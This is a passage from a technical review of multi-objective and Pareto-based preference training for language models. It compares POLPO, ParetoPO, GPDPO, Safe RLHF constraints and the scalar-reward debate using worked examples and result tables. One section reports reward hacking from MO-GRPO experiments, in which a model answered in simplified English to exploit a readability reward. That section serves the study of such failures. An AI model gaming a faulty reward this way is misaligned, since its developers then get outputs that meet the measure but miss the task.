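Yamashita and colleagues showed the difference in a small experiment with FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. The program returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. They trained a simple policy that fills in three branches of a program, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three strings. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate test.

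Only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs are correct. A policy that never improved on its random start would have about a one-in-six chance of writing a correct program within the whole training budget of 512,000 samples. Training with the all-pass reward therefore never produced a policy with a 90% chance of writing a correct program, in any run of the three versions of the task, which used divisors (3, 5), (3, 7) and (3, 11). POLPO reached that level in all five runs of each version, after an average of about 96,000 to 100,000 programs. GRPO with the pass-rate reward reached it in three, three and one of the five runs, respectively.

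With divisors 3 and 11, the pass-rate policy had an average pass rate of 98.07% after 153,600 programs, but it passed the test for input 33 only 0.03% of the time, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

Training with the pass-rate reward gets stuck because of how the programs are structured. A program that checks for multiples of 3 and then for multiples of 11 fails only on 33, where it returns "Fizz", so it passes 59 of the 60 tests. To fix the error, the policy has to put a check for 33 before the other two. A program that checks for 33 and then for 3, but has no check for 11, passes on 33 and fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55. It passes only 56 of the 60 tests, so GRPO discourages it relative to the first program. Neither program dominates the other, so POLPO doesn't penalise the one that has solved the hard case.

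To separate the effect of the ordering from that of the loss, the experiment included POLPO-Rate, which uses POLPO's loss but ranks programs by pass rate. POLPO-Rate needed more programs than POLPO on the first two versions and failed in two of five runs on the third.

Using pass rates was no more reliable when correct programs were easy to find. With divisors 3 and 5 and a search limited to divisors up to 15, POLPO-Rate succeeded in only one run. The all-pass reward succeeded in all five, after an average of 131,000 programs, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

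### POLPO on real code and instructions

The advantage is smaller with language models. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems on which a model's program passed all three tests, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. The Pareto versions of GRPO and DPO use the same dominance relations as POLPO but different losses.

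| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 |
| GRPO-Pareto | 40.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.4 |
| DPO-Pareto | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
| POLPO-Rate | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 |

POLPO and POLPO-Rate use the same loss, learning rate and other settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the partial order. POLPO scores 2.7 points higher on the smaller model and 0.5 points higher on the larger. POLPO-Rate's results vary by about two points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish either gain. The 2.7-point gain is also surprisingly large, because the two orderings differ only when a group contains incomparable programs. With three tests per problem, this happened in at most about 8% of the smaller model's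 groups and 3% of the larger model's.

GRPO-Pareto puts POLPO's equal-score coefficients, like those in the three-program table, into GRPO's update. It did no better than plain GRPO, so Yamashita and colleagues infer that the improvement appears to need both the dominance relations and the likelihood.

That inference is doubtful, because the likelihood hardly changes the coefficients in these runs. With β at 0.001, training has to move the log-probabilities of two responses apart by 100 to change a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.475. Each batch also produces only one update, so GRPO's clipping never takes effect. GRPO-Pareto differs from POLPO in two other ways. It divides each response's contribution by its length, and it uses GRPO's learning rate, which is 2 × 10⁻⁶ for one model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for POLPO. Running GRPO-Pareto at POLPO's learning rate and without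 the division by length would show whether the likelihood matters.

On APPS, a set of competition-style problems with varying numbers of tests, POLPO solved 25.9% of 1,000 introductory problems, compared with 24.3% for the best scalar-reward method. DPO-Pareto and GraphDPO, which compares each response with all those it dominates, solved 21.7% and 21.8%, fewer than any scalar-reward method did. Each figure comes from a single training run.

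The general approach of learning from dominance did better in instruction following. In one dataset, each prompt has up to five checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. POLPO satisfied all of them on 61.3% of test prompts, DPO-Pareto on 61.0%, GraphDPO on 59.6% and GRPO with the pass-rate reward on 57.1%. POLPO's lead over GRPO was 2.0 points on prompts with one constraint and 5.7 on prompts with five. Since DPO-Pareto did almost as well as POLPO, most of the gain doesn't depend on modelling the whole ranking.

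MathIF combines mathematics problems with constraints of this kind. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on 420 examples, with and without a reasoning phase before the answer.

| Method | Right answer, no reasoning phase | Right answer and all constraints | Right answer, with reasoning phase | Right answer and all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 31.4% | 20.2% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
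| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 27.1% | 19.3% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| DPO-Pareto | not reported | not reported | 40.2% | 31.9% |
| POLPO | 26.9% | 21.4% | 40.2% | 33.8% |

POLPO has the highest combined score in both settings, but it beats the next best method by only five examples in one and eight in the other. Without the reasoning phase, it gets fewer answers right than GRPO with the all-pass reward but makes up the difference by following more of the instructions. The dominance relation doesn't reflect that a developer might care more about the mathematics than about a missing bullet point.

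### ParetoPO: ranks first, weights second

POLPO ignores incomparable pairs. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks every response in the group. Its method, ParetoPO, trains models to answer questions correctly with few calls to a search engine or a Python interpreter. The first reward is for a correct answer. The second is exp(−0.7 · |calls − fewest|), where "fewest" is the smallest number of calls in any successful attempt at that question so far, so one unnecessary call roughly halves this reward.

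Training has two stages. The first lasts one pass over the data and uses a weighted sum of correctness and efficiency, normally with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is multiplied by a smoothed version of the hypervolume factor from dynamic reward weighting, which GRPO's normalisation should also cancel. Li and colleagues prove that the first stage eventually covers every supported point, but their proof assumes that it explores all directions of preference densely, and multiplying the whole sum by one factor doesn't change the direction of preference.

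The second stage sorts each group by dominance. Rank 1 contains the non-dominated responses, rank 2 those that become non-dominated once rank 1 is removed, and so on. The advantage is

(number of ranks − rank + 1) + β (q − 0.5),

where q is the response's weighted sum, rescaled so that it runs from 0 for the lowest in its rank to 1 for the highest. If all the sums in a rank are equal, q is 0.5. This β is a scaling factor of at most 1, unrelated to the KL penalty. The next table applies the formula to the four-response example with β = 1, for three weights on helpfulness.

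| Response | Rank | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer, hazardous step | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B: flat refusal | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C: partial, safer answer | 1 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| D: poorer version of C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At equal weights, A and B have weighted sums of 0.5 and C has 0.4, so q is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The advantages are 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. They depend on the weights again, so C can never come first, as before. If training measures these advantages against the group mean of 1.875, C is below average and the update discourages it. With β = 0, the advantages would be 2, 2, 2 and 1, and C would be above average. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, C has an advantage of 1.75 against a mean of 1.81, so the weights still determine the direction of its update.

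Rescaling within a rank also discards the size of the difference. If C's sum were 0.499 instead of 0.4, its advantage would still be 1.5.

The ranks also order some pairs that dominance does not. A and D are incomparable, yet A outranks D because the group includes C, which dominates D. When the weight on helpfulness is 0.8, B scores 0.2 on the weighted sum and D scores 0.3, so a developer who chose that weight would prefer D, but B still gets the higher advantage. ParetoPO therefore goes against the weights for some pairs that dominance does not order, and follows them for others.

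### ParetoPO's results

The experiments covered five mathematics benchmarks and two sets of questions that require searching for facts. The table shows one of each: MATH500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Natural Questions with a 3-billion-parameter model. OTC-GRPO is an earlier method that also rewards sparing tool use.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Tool calls | Natural Questions accuracy | Tool calls |
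|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 77.8% | 2.1 | 40.4% | 1.4 |
| OTC-GRPO | 74.0% | 1.3 | 44.4% | 1.0 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| ParetoPO without Pareto ranking | 77.0% | 1.0 | 46.9% | 1.0 |
| ParetoPO without dynamic weighting | 79.1% | 0.9 | 47.3% | 0.9 |

ParetoPO had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on every benchmark at both model sizes. It dominates both baselines except on AIME 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter model, where OTC-GRPO matched its accuracy with slightly fewer tool calls.

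Replacing Pareto ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered scores by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on Natural Questions. If GRPO cancels the hypervolume factor, removing dynamic weighting should have no effect, and the drops of 0.9 and 0.7 points in the last row are noise. The effect of ranking is then clearly larger than the noise on MATH500 but not on Natural Questions. Even without ranking, ParetoPO beat OTC-GRPO by 2.5 points on Natural Questions, so most of its lead there came from other parts of the training recipe.

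The results also depended heavily on the weights, although the method was designed to avoid this. Lowering the weight on accuracy from 0.6 to 0.2, and raising the other weight from 0.4 to 0.8, reduced MATH500 accuracy from 80.0% to 71.5% and tool calls from 0.9 to 0.6. The results were much steadier when the weight on accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.8, with accuracy staying above 78%.

Correctness and economy conflict less than they might seem to. A correct answer with the fewest calls scores (1, 1) and dominates everything else, so this task has an ideal response too. Li and colleagues note that unnecessary calls can add noise and lengthen the agent's work, which would explain why cutting them raised accuracy.

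### GPDPO: recovering comparisons that a filter discards

GD²PO drops any response that is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. Xu, Chen and colleagues keep this filter in their method, GPDPO, but look for dominance between the dropped responses and the others. They first used tool-calling data to measure what the filter loses. With two rewards, 23% of the dropped responses had exactly the right sequence of tool calls, and 88% dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group. With three rewards, the figures were 27% and 87%.

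The filter's decisions were also unstable. Enlarging the group around a fixed response from 4 to 64 changed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

GPDPO collects every dominance pair in which the filter dropped at least one response. For a pair with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, it adds the loss

−log σ( β [u(y⁺) − u(y⁻)] ),

where u is the average log-ratio per token between the current policy and the one that sampled the responses. This resembles DPO with a reference model that moves along with training. Gradients flow only through the dropped responses, because the retained ones already contribute to the ordinary loss. The experiments multiplied the extra loss by 0.1.

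GPDPO changes nothing in the four-response example because the filter drops only A and B, which neither dominate nor are dominated by any other response. The only dominance pair, C and D, remains.

Suppose the group also contains E, a less useful hazardous answer that scores (0.8, 0). The group averages become 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.34 for harmlessness. C is now below one average and above the other, so the filter drops it as well. GPDPO then recovers two pairs, A over E and C over D. Training on the first pair makes the better hazardous answer more likely relative to the worse one. Dominance justifies only this relative change and does not establish whether A is preferable to a refusal.

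The main test used 597 questions from API-Bank and the same two or three kinds of reward as GD²PO's experiments on that benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, two rewards | Qwen3-4B, two rewards | Qwen3-1.7B, three rewards | Qwen3-4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| GDPO | 61.0 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| GD²PO | 62.5 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
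| GPDPO | 65.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO came first in all four columns, but its lead over the next best method ranges from 3 to 15 questions. Each figure comes from a single evaluation of one selected run, and GD²PO's results on this benchmark varied by several points between runs.

The most informative ablation kept the extra pairwise loss but ordered responses by summed reward instead of dominance. On the smaller model with two rewards, accuracy fell from 64.99% to 61.81%, slightly below GD²PO's 62.48%. The extra loss alone therefore didn't help in this run, and the gain depended on pairs in which one response was at least as good as the other on both rewards. Requiring the winner to be strictly better on both also lowered accuracy, to 63.48%, probably because it excluded pairs that tie on one reward.

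### Groups in which no response dominates another

Suppose a policy returns A, B and C a third of the time each and never returns D. Its expected rewards are (0.467, 0.467). An even mix of A and B would get (0.5, 0.5), so the policy isn't Pareto-optimal. It isn't even Pareto-stationary, because shifting a little probability from C equally to A and B raises both expected rewards.

Training on dominance alone would not change this policy, because all three pairs are incomparable. Every response has Pareto rank 1, and POLPO's loss is zero for every group. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group without a dominance relation gives no signal, and suggest looking for sampling strategies that produce more comparisons. GPDPO gets no pairs from these groups either, though its ordinary loss still makes C less likely. ParetoPO changes the policy, but only through its weights. With equal weights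 and β = 1, A and B each get an advantage of 1.5 and C gets 0.5.

Li and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their second stage that seems to exclude this outcome. Let g be the expected update. They show that, at every policy where training settles, g · d = 0 for any direction d that lowers no expected reward to first order. They describe this as the standard condition that no direction improves all objectives at once.

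The condition is much weaker than Pareto stationarity. If the expected update g is zero, g · d is zero for every direction d, including directions that would improve every objective. The uniform policy over A, B and C satisfies the condition when β = 0, because dominance gives it no update. The proof shows that training stops where the expected update is zero, which implies Pareto stationarity only if the update is never zero while some direction would improve every objective.

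A dominance-only update can also lower every expected reward. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per response, as before, and starts with all four responses equally likely. POLPO trains only on the comparison of C over D, so it raises C's number, lowers D's by the same amount and leaves A's and B's unchanged. The expected rewards start at (0.425, 0.425) and peak at about (0.433, 0.433), when D's share has fallen from 25% to 11%. They then decline because C's growing share now comes mainly from A and B. They return to their starting level when C's share reaches about 69% and approach (0.4, 0.4) if training continues.

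This also contradicts a lemma that the convergence proof relies on, which states that the expected update never opposes a direction that raises every reward. For groups of two with β = 0, ParetoPO's advantages, measured against the group mean, produce the same push from D to C. Once the expected rewards are declining, reversing the update would raise both.

Whether the decline is a failure depends on what the developer values. Over the same training period, the average of each response's lower score rises from 0.175 to about 0.285, because the model gives more partial answers and fewer hazardous ones or refusals. A developer who judges each response by its lower score would welcome the change. But the outcome depends on which responses happened to dominate another response in the sample. If the sample had contained a poorer version of the hazardous answer instead of D, the same procedure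 would have made A more common.

### Comparisons thin out as rewards are added

Adding a reward can make a comparable pair of responses incomparable, but it can make an incomparable pair comparable only if the two responses tied on all the earlier rewards. If each response's m scores are independent and continuous, ties don't occur, and each of the two responses has a (1/2)ᵐ chance of being higher on every reward. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore 2 · (1/2)ᵐ, or 2^(1−m). The table gives this chance and two averages for a group of eight responses.

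| Rewards | Chance that two responses are comparable | Comparable pairs out of 28 | Non-dominated responses out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.75 | 6.7 |

With five rewards, POLPO would learn from fewer than two comparisons per group on average. ParetoPO would put nearly seven of the eight responses in rank 1, so its weights would determine most of the order. Li and colleagues point out that ranking small groups takes little compute even when many responses are non-dominated, but this doesn't make more pairs comparable. Larger groups help, since 16 responses form 120 pairs, of which 7.5 would be comparable on average, but sampling 16 responses takes twice as much compute as sampling eight.

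Dominance is more common with pass-or-fail checks, because responses often tie on a check and a tie doesn't prevent dominance. If each of five independent checks passes half the time, one response dominates the other in about 41% of pairs, compared with 6.25% for scores that never tie. Correlation between real tests also makes dominance more likely, since a program with a sound approach tends to pass most of them. In the coding runs of Yamashita and colleagues, at most about 1% of groups had differing test results but no dominance relation. On APPS, 84% of the groups that were not yet fully solved gave POLPO a signal early in training and 73% later on.

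Dominance becomes rarer as the rewards conflict more. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, one response dominates the other in about 90% of pairs. With a correlation of −0.8, the share is about 20%, and with −1 it is zero. Dominance therefore gives the most guidance when the rewards nearly agree, which is also when a plain sum is least likely to go wrong.

All three papers tested dominance under conditions that favour it. They trained models of at most 7 billion parameters on automatic rewards such as test results, exact answers, format checks and counts of words or tool calls. Reward models trained on human preferences produce continuous scores, so exact ties are rare and a small, possibly noisy difference on one reward can make two responses incomparable. For helpfulness and harmlessness, whose preference labels can conflict sharply, a group of eight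 responses may contain far fewer than the 14 comparable pairs that independent scores would give.

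## What being non-dominated does not guarantee

In the drain example, the hazardous answer A has the lowest possible harmlessness score, yet it is non-dominated because no other response is as helpful. A policy that always returns A is also Pareto-optimal. Dominance only compares responses with one another, so a non-dominated response can still be unacceptable. The comparisons also rely on measured scores, which may be noisy or easy to exploit.

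### Limits on average harm

Developers can set a minimum standard by adding a constraint. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is an early example for language models. It looks for the highest expected helpfulness reward among policies whose expected harm, scored by a separate cost model, is at most a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the training objective as the average of

r(x, y) − λ( c(x, y) − d ),

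where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the second step as

log λ (new) = log λ + αλJ,

where α is a learning rate and J is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once it is within it.

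At any moment in training, the Safe RLHF objective is a weighted sum. The term λd is the same for every response, so it does not affect the policy. Safe RLHF also divides the objective by 1 + λ, which makes the weights 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on avoiding harm. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes λ as a coefficient that controls the weight on cost.

Suppose the developer of the drain model requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.6, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model. The multiplier settles at about 1.14, which gives weights of 0.47 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness. A developer who had guessed those weights would have reached the same policy without a constraint. The constraint is useful because it lets the developer specify how much harm is tolerable and use training to find the weights.

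If the starting model already meets the limit, λ shrinks towards zero and training stops rewarding gains in harmlessness, even those that wouldn't reduce helpfulness. This may be why Safe RLHF barely raised harmlessness on the PKU prompts in the GAPO experiments.

A limit on the average doesn't protect individual users. The drain policy that meets the 0.6 requirement still gives the hazardous answer 28% of the time, because its refusals raise the average. To prevent this, the developer can set the cost at 1 for any response whose harmlessness is below a floor and 0 for the rest. The average cost is then the share of responses below the floor. With a floor of 0.35, a limit of 1% and no KL penalty, the best policy returns the partial answer C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time. No weighted sum of the original scores ranks C first, but because the floor is non-linear, helpfulness minus λ times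 the new cost does whenever λ is above 0.6.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. A simple test of this kind would score responses to new prompts and require their average cost to be below the limit by a margin that allows for sampling error. If 1,000 responses have costs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin for 95% confidence is about 0.026, so the average would have to be below 0.374 to support a limit of 0.4. Such a guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, which may not match the actual harm.

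*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, and RAD replaces the limit on the average with a dominance condition on whole distributions. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

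*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. Penalizing every unit of cost at a fixed rate would give an ordinary weighted sum, but a penalty can also apply only to the amount beyond the limit. In the drain example without a KL penalty, if the objective loses more than 1 for each unit by which average harmlessness falls short of 0.6, the only optimum is a mix of 60% refusals and 40% hazardous answers, which no fixed weights can make the only optimum.

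### Strict priorities

A lexicographic order ranks alternatives by one reward and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. If harmlessness comes first, the drain responses rank B, C, D, A.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite lexicographic orders as preferences that no scalar can represent. One such order ranks responses by harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Suppose both scores can take any value from 0 to 1 and some function u gives higher numbers to higher-ranked responses. At each level of harmlessness, u is higher for a fully helpful response than for an unhelpful one, so there is an interval between the two values. These intervals can't overlap, because any gain in harmlessness outranks any gain in helpfulness. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other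 interval contains, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of harmlessness. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and the levels are uncountable, so u can't exist.

Rounding the scores removes this obstacle. If both scores are multiples of 0.01, a weighted sum with weights of 101 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness reproduces the order exactly, because the smallest difference in harmlessness changes the sum by 1.01, more than the largest possible difference in helpfulness can.

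But a developer seldom wants a strict order. Learned scores rarely tie, so helpfulness would almost never count, and a refusal would beat an excellent answer that scored 0.001 lower on harmlessness. A thresholded version treats all responses above a floor as equally harmless. With a floor of 0.35, B and C tie on harmlessness and C wins on helpfulness, but with a floor of 0.5 only the refusal qualifies. The developer now has to choose a floor instead of weights, and that choice matters just as much.

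### Errors in the scores

Suppose one response is truly better than another by the same amount, δ, on each of m rewards, and each measured difference has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation δ. The measured difference on any one reward has the right sign 84.1% of the time. The better response dominates in the measurements only if all m differences have the right sign, which has probability 0.841ᵐ. An equal-weight sum ranks the two responses correctly whenever the total measured difference has the right sign. The true total difference is mδ and the noise in the total has standard deviation √m · δ, so the sum becomes more accurate as rewards are added.

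| Rewards | Dominance ranks the pair correctly | Dominance reverses it | Sum ranks it correctly | Sum reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 2.5% | 92% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.4% | 96% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.01% | 99% | 1.3% |

Dominance makes fewer mistakes than a sum because it leaves more pairs unranked. A sum can also avoid mistakes by leaving pairs unranked when their totals are close. With two rewards and a cut-off of about 0.77δ, both methods reverse 2.5% of pairs, but the sum ranks 81% correctly and dominance 71%. With five rewards and equal reversal rates, the sum ranks 77% correctly and dominance 42%. Dominance is therefore an inefficient way to guard against noise if that is the only aim.

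This example favours the sum because one response is better by the same amount on every reward, so any positive weights would favour it. If the response is truly better by δ on one reward and worse by δ on another, the pair is incomparable, and a sum has to assume an exchange rate between the two rewards. Noise can still cause dominance to rank this incomparable pair, because the two measured differences have the same sign 27% of the time.

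Much of the caution is lost when the reward models' errors are correlated. Two reward models often share training data or most of a network, so both may overrate the same response, for instance because it is long. The next table repeats the calculation for two rewards at different levels of correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | Dominance correct | Dominance reversed | Sum correct | Sum reversed |
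|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 2.5% | 92% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.3% | 88% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 84% | 15.9% | 84% | 15.9% |

When the errors are identical, a second reward adds no information about this pair, and the two methods always give the same answer. Agreement among several rewards is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

A margin can make dominance stricter or more lenient. Requiring a response to score at least 0.5δ higher on both of two rewards cuts reversals from 2.5% to 0.4%, but it also cuts correct rankings from 71% to 48%. Treating differences smaller than 0.5δ as ties instead raises correct rankings to 81% and reversals to 3.7%. With five rewards, this more lenient rule raises correct rankings from 42% to 71% and reversals from 0.01% to about 0.2%.

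The lenient margin can hide a slow decline in one objective. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and each new response is 0.1 more helpful and 0.04 less harmless than the one before. Each response beats its predecessor because the loss in harmlessness is within the margin, but after ten steps harmlessness has fallen by 0.4. Comparing responses with a fixed reference as well as with each other would reveal the decline.

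### Exploiting one faulty reward

A response that scores higher than all the others on one reward can't be dominated, however badly it scores on the rest. A response can therefore be non-dominated just because it exploits a faulty reward to get the highest score on it.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward was higher for text without difficult Japanese words, and one model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid Japanese altogether. In their example, it returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 and 0.69. Neither response dominates the other, and the English text has the higher equal-weight sum, 1.56 to 1.09.

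Dominance-based training on this pair would neither reinforce nor discourage the exploit. If the group also contained an English text that was less readable and less accurate, training would favour the better of the two exploits.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, as GDPO does before its final step. Under plain GRPO, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising first makes both correlations 0.71. The table shows results for two of the models on the Japanese task. The last column gives each method's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training.

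| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

For each model, neither the GRPO policy nor the MO-GRPO policy dominates the other, so a check for non-dominated policies would keep the GRPO policy that exploits the reward. Checking whether each trained policy dominates the untrained one would be more informative. MO-GRPO's policy did so in all five combinations of model and language tested by Ichihara and colleagues, while GRPO lowered accuracy in all five. Failing this second check is only a warning sign, because GRPO's win rate was still above 50% in three of the five combinations.

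MO-GRPO is a scalarisation, so its success doesn't support Pareto-based training. Fixed scales worked nearly as well. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, kept them constant, and again saw no exploit. They conclude that the important thing is a reasonable reward scale.

Repairing the faulty reward also helped. On translation into Chinese, Llama trained with GRPO produced non-Chinese text for 68.7% of the test sentences. A large readability penalty for such outputs cut that share to 1.2% and raised GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

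Whether a repair makes an exploit dominated depends on where the developer adds it. The penalty gave non-Chinese text a very poor readability score, so a proper translation could now be better on both rewards. A separate third reward for writing Chinese would have left the exploit non-dominated, because the exploit would still have had the best readability score. By contrast, adding a term to a weighted sum can demote an exploit if the term's weight is large enough, and so can a floor.

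The evidence is limited to models of about 3 billion parameters, and Ichihara and colleagues ran no human evaluation. Balancing the rewards also does not always produce progress. In a test that paired a general quality reward with a conflicting reward for answer length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues call this the optimal behaviour for conflicting rewards, but a developer might reasonably consider it a failure to learn.

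### From learned rewards to true ones

A policy that is Pareto-optimal under learned rewards may not be Pareto-optimal under the qualities those rewards are meant to measure. Pareto optimality is preserved if each learned reward equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constant can vary with the prompt because it shifts every policy's average reward equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfectly trained reward model differs from the true reward only by such a constant.

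Other distortions can change which policies are Pareto optimal, even if they preserve the ranking of responses on each reward and therefore dominance between single responses. If the learned scores are the square roots of the true ones, always returning C earns about (0.63, 0.63), and no mix of A and B dominates it, although an even mix does under the true scores.

Errors in the learned rewards do limited damage if they are small for every policy. Suppose each policy's average learned rewards are within ε of its average true rewards. Then a policy that is Pareto-optimal under the learned rewards can't be truly worse than another by more than 2ε on every reward, because the other policy would also score higher on every learned reward. It may still be worse by much more than 2ε on one reward. The error bound must hold for every policy, including those that an optimiser finds by exploiting the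 reward model, and accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish this.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be learned without separate labels for each objective. In this setting, a person comparing two alternatives can prefer either one, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. Earlier methods usually discarded pairs that people couldn't rank, but Drago and colleagues use these pairs as information about where objectives conflict.

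Their model extends Bradley–Terry to the four answers. It gives each answer a score, and an answer is more probable the higher its score is relative to the others. If d is the list of true differences between two alternatives, the scores are:

- half the sum of d for preferring one alternative, and minus that amount for preferring the other
- a constant for calling them equivalent
- a constant plus a multiple of the standard deviation of d for calling them incomparable.

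The answers therefore depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With three objectives, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and practically the same spread, so people following this model would answer both the same way. No amount of data of this kind can show whether one objective conflicts with two others or with only one.

With two objectives, the learned rewards match the true ones, except that the labels may be swapped and the size of the conflict between the objectives may be wrong. Drago and colleagues prove that policies found with positive weights on these learned rewards are Pareto-optimal under the true ones. But if training underestimates the conflict, the policies cover only part of the true frontier.

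With three objectives, the exact guarantee holds only for weights close enough to equal, which in the worst case is about 60% of all combinations. For the rest, no other policy can improve every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. In the worst case, the exact guarantee covers only about 30% of weights with four objectives and 13% with five. Drago and colleagues describe the information the answers provide about the separate rewards as vacuous beyond three objectives. The policy that is best for equal weights carries over with any number of objectives.

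These results assume that people's answers follow the model and that training finds a reward function that reproduces those answers exactly. Collecting separate labels for each objective, as Safe RLHF does, avoids the ambiguity but costs more.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In their view, an agent in a rich enough environment would need perception, language and social skills to earn even a simple reward, such as one point for each round pebble it collects. Their reward is a single number, which they argue can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

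Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a reward vector with one entry. They make several further arguments:

- Weighted sums miss concave parts of the frontier.
- An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, but an agent that sees only the total has little to go on.
- Separate rewards help to explain a bad decision, because people can see what the agent traded away.
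- The pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

The argument from concave regions is weak for policies that can randomise, since mixing policies can give average returns at least as good as those in the concave regions. The argument about changing priorities is stronger, and methods that serve many trade-offs with one model depend on it. The safety argument is only partly relevant to Silver and colleagues' claim, because they are explaining how abilities might arise and don't claim that a reward for collecting pebbles would be safe. But Vamplew and colleagues are right that *Reward is enough* gives no guidance on which reward would produce an AI system aligned with human interests.

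Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make part of the dispute precise by listing the conditions under which a scalar can represent a preference. Transitivity rules out cycles. The drain example shows how familiar multi-objective rules break the other three conditions for a scalar utility:

- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair, even if the verdict is indifference. Dominance gives none for A and C.
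- Independence requires a preference to survive when both options are mixed with the same third option. Judged by the minimum of their average rewards, A and B tie at 0. Mixing each half and half with B should preserve the tie, but it gives 0.5 for the mix of A and B and 0 for B alone.
- Continuity requires that, if C ranks between A and B, some mix of A and B is exactly as good as C. Under a lexicographic order on the averages, with harmlessness first, a mix with 40% B ties with C on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness, while any smaller share of B loses. No mix is exactly as good.

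A fifth condition concerns how rewards add up over time. It matters for agents that act over many steps, but not for a language model that receives one score at the end of its response. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some multi-step tasks have no suitable reward based only on the current step.

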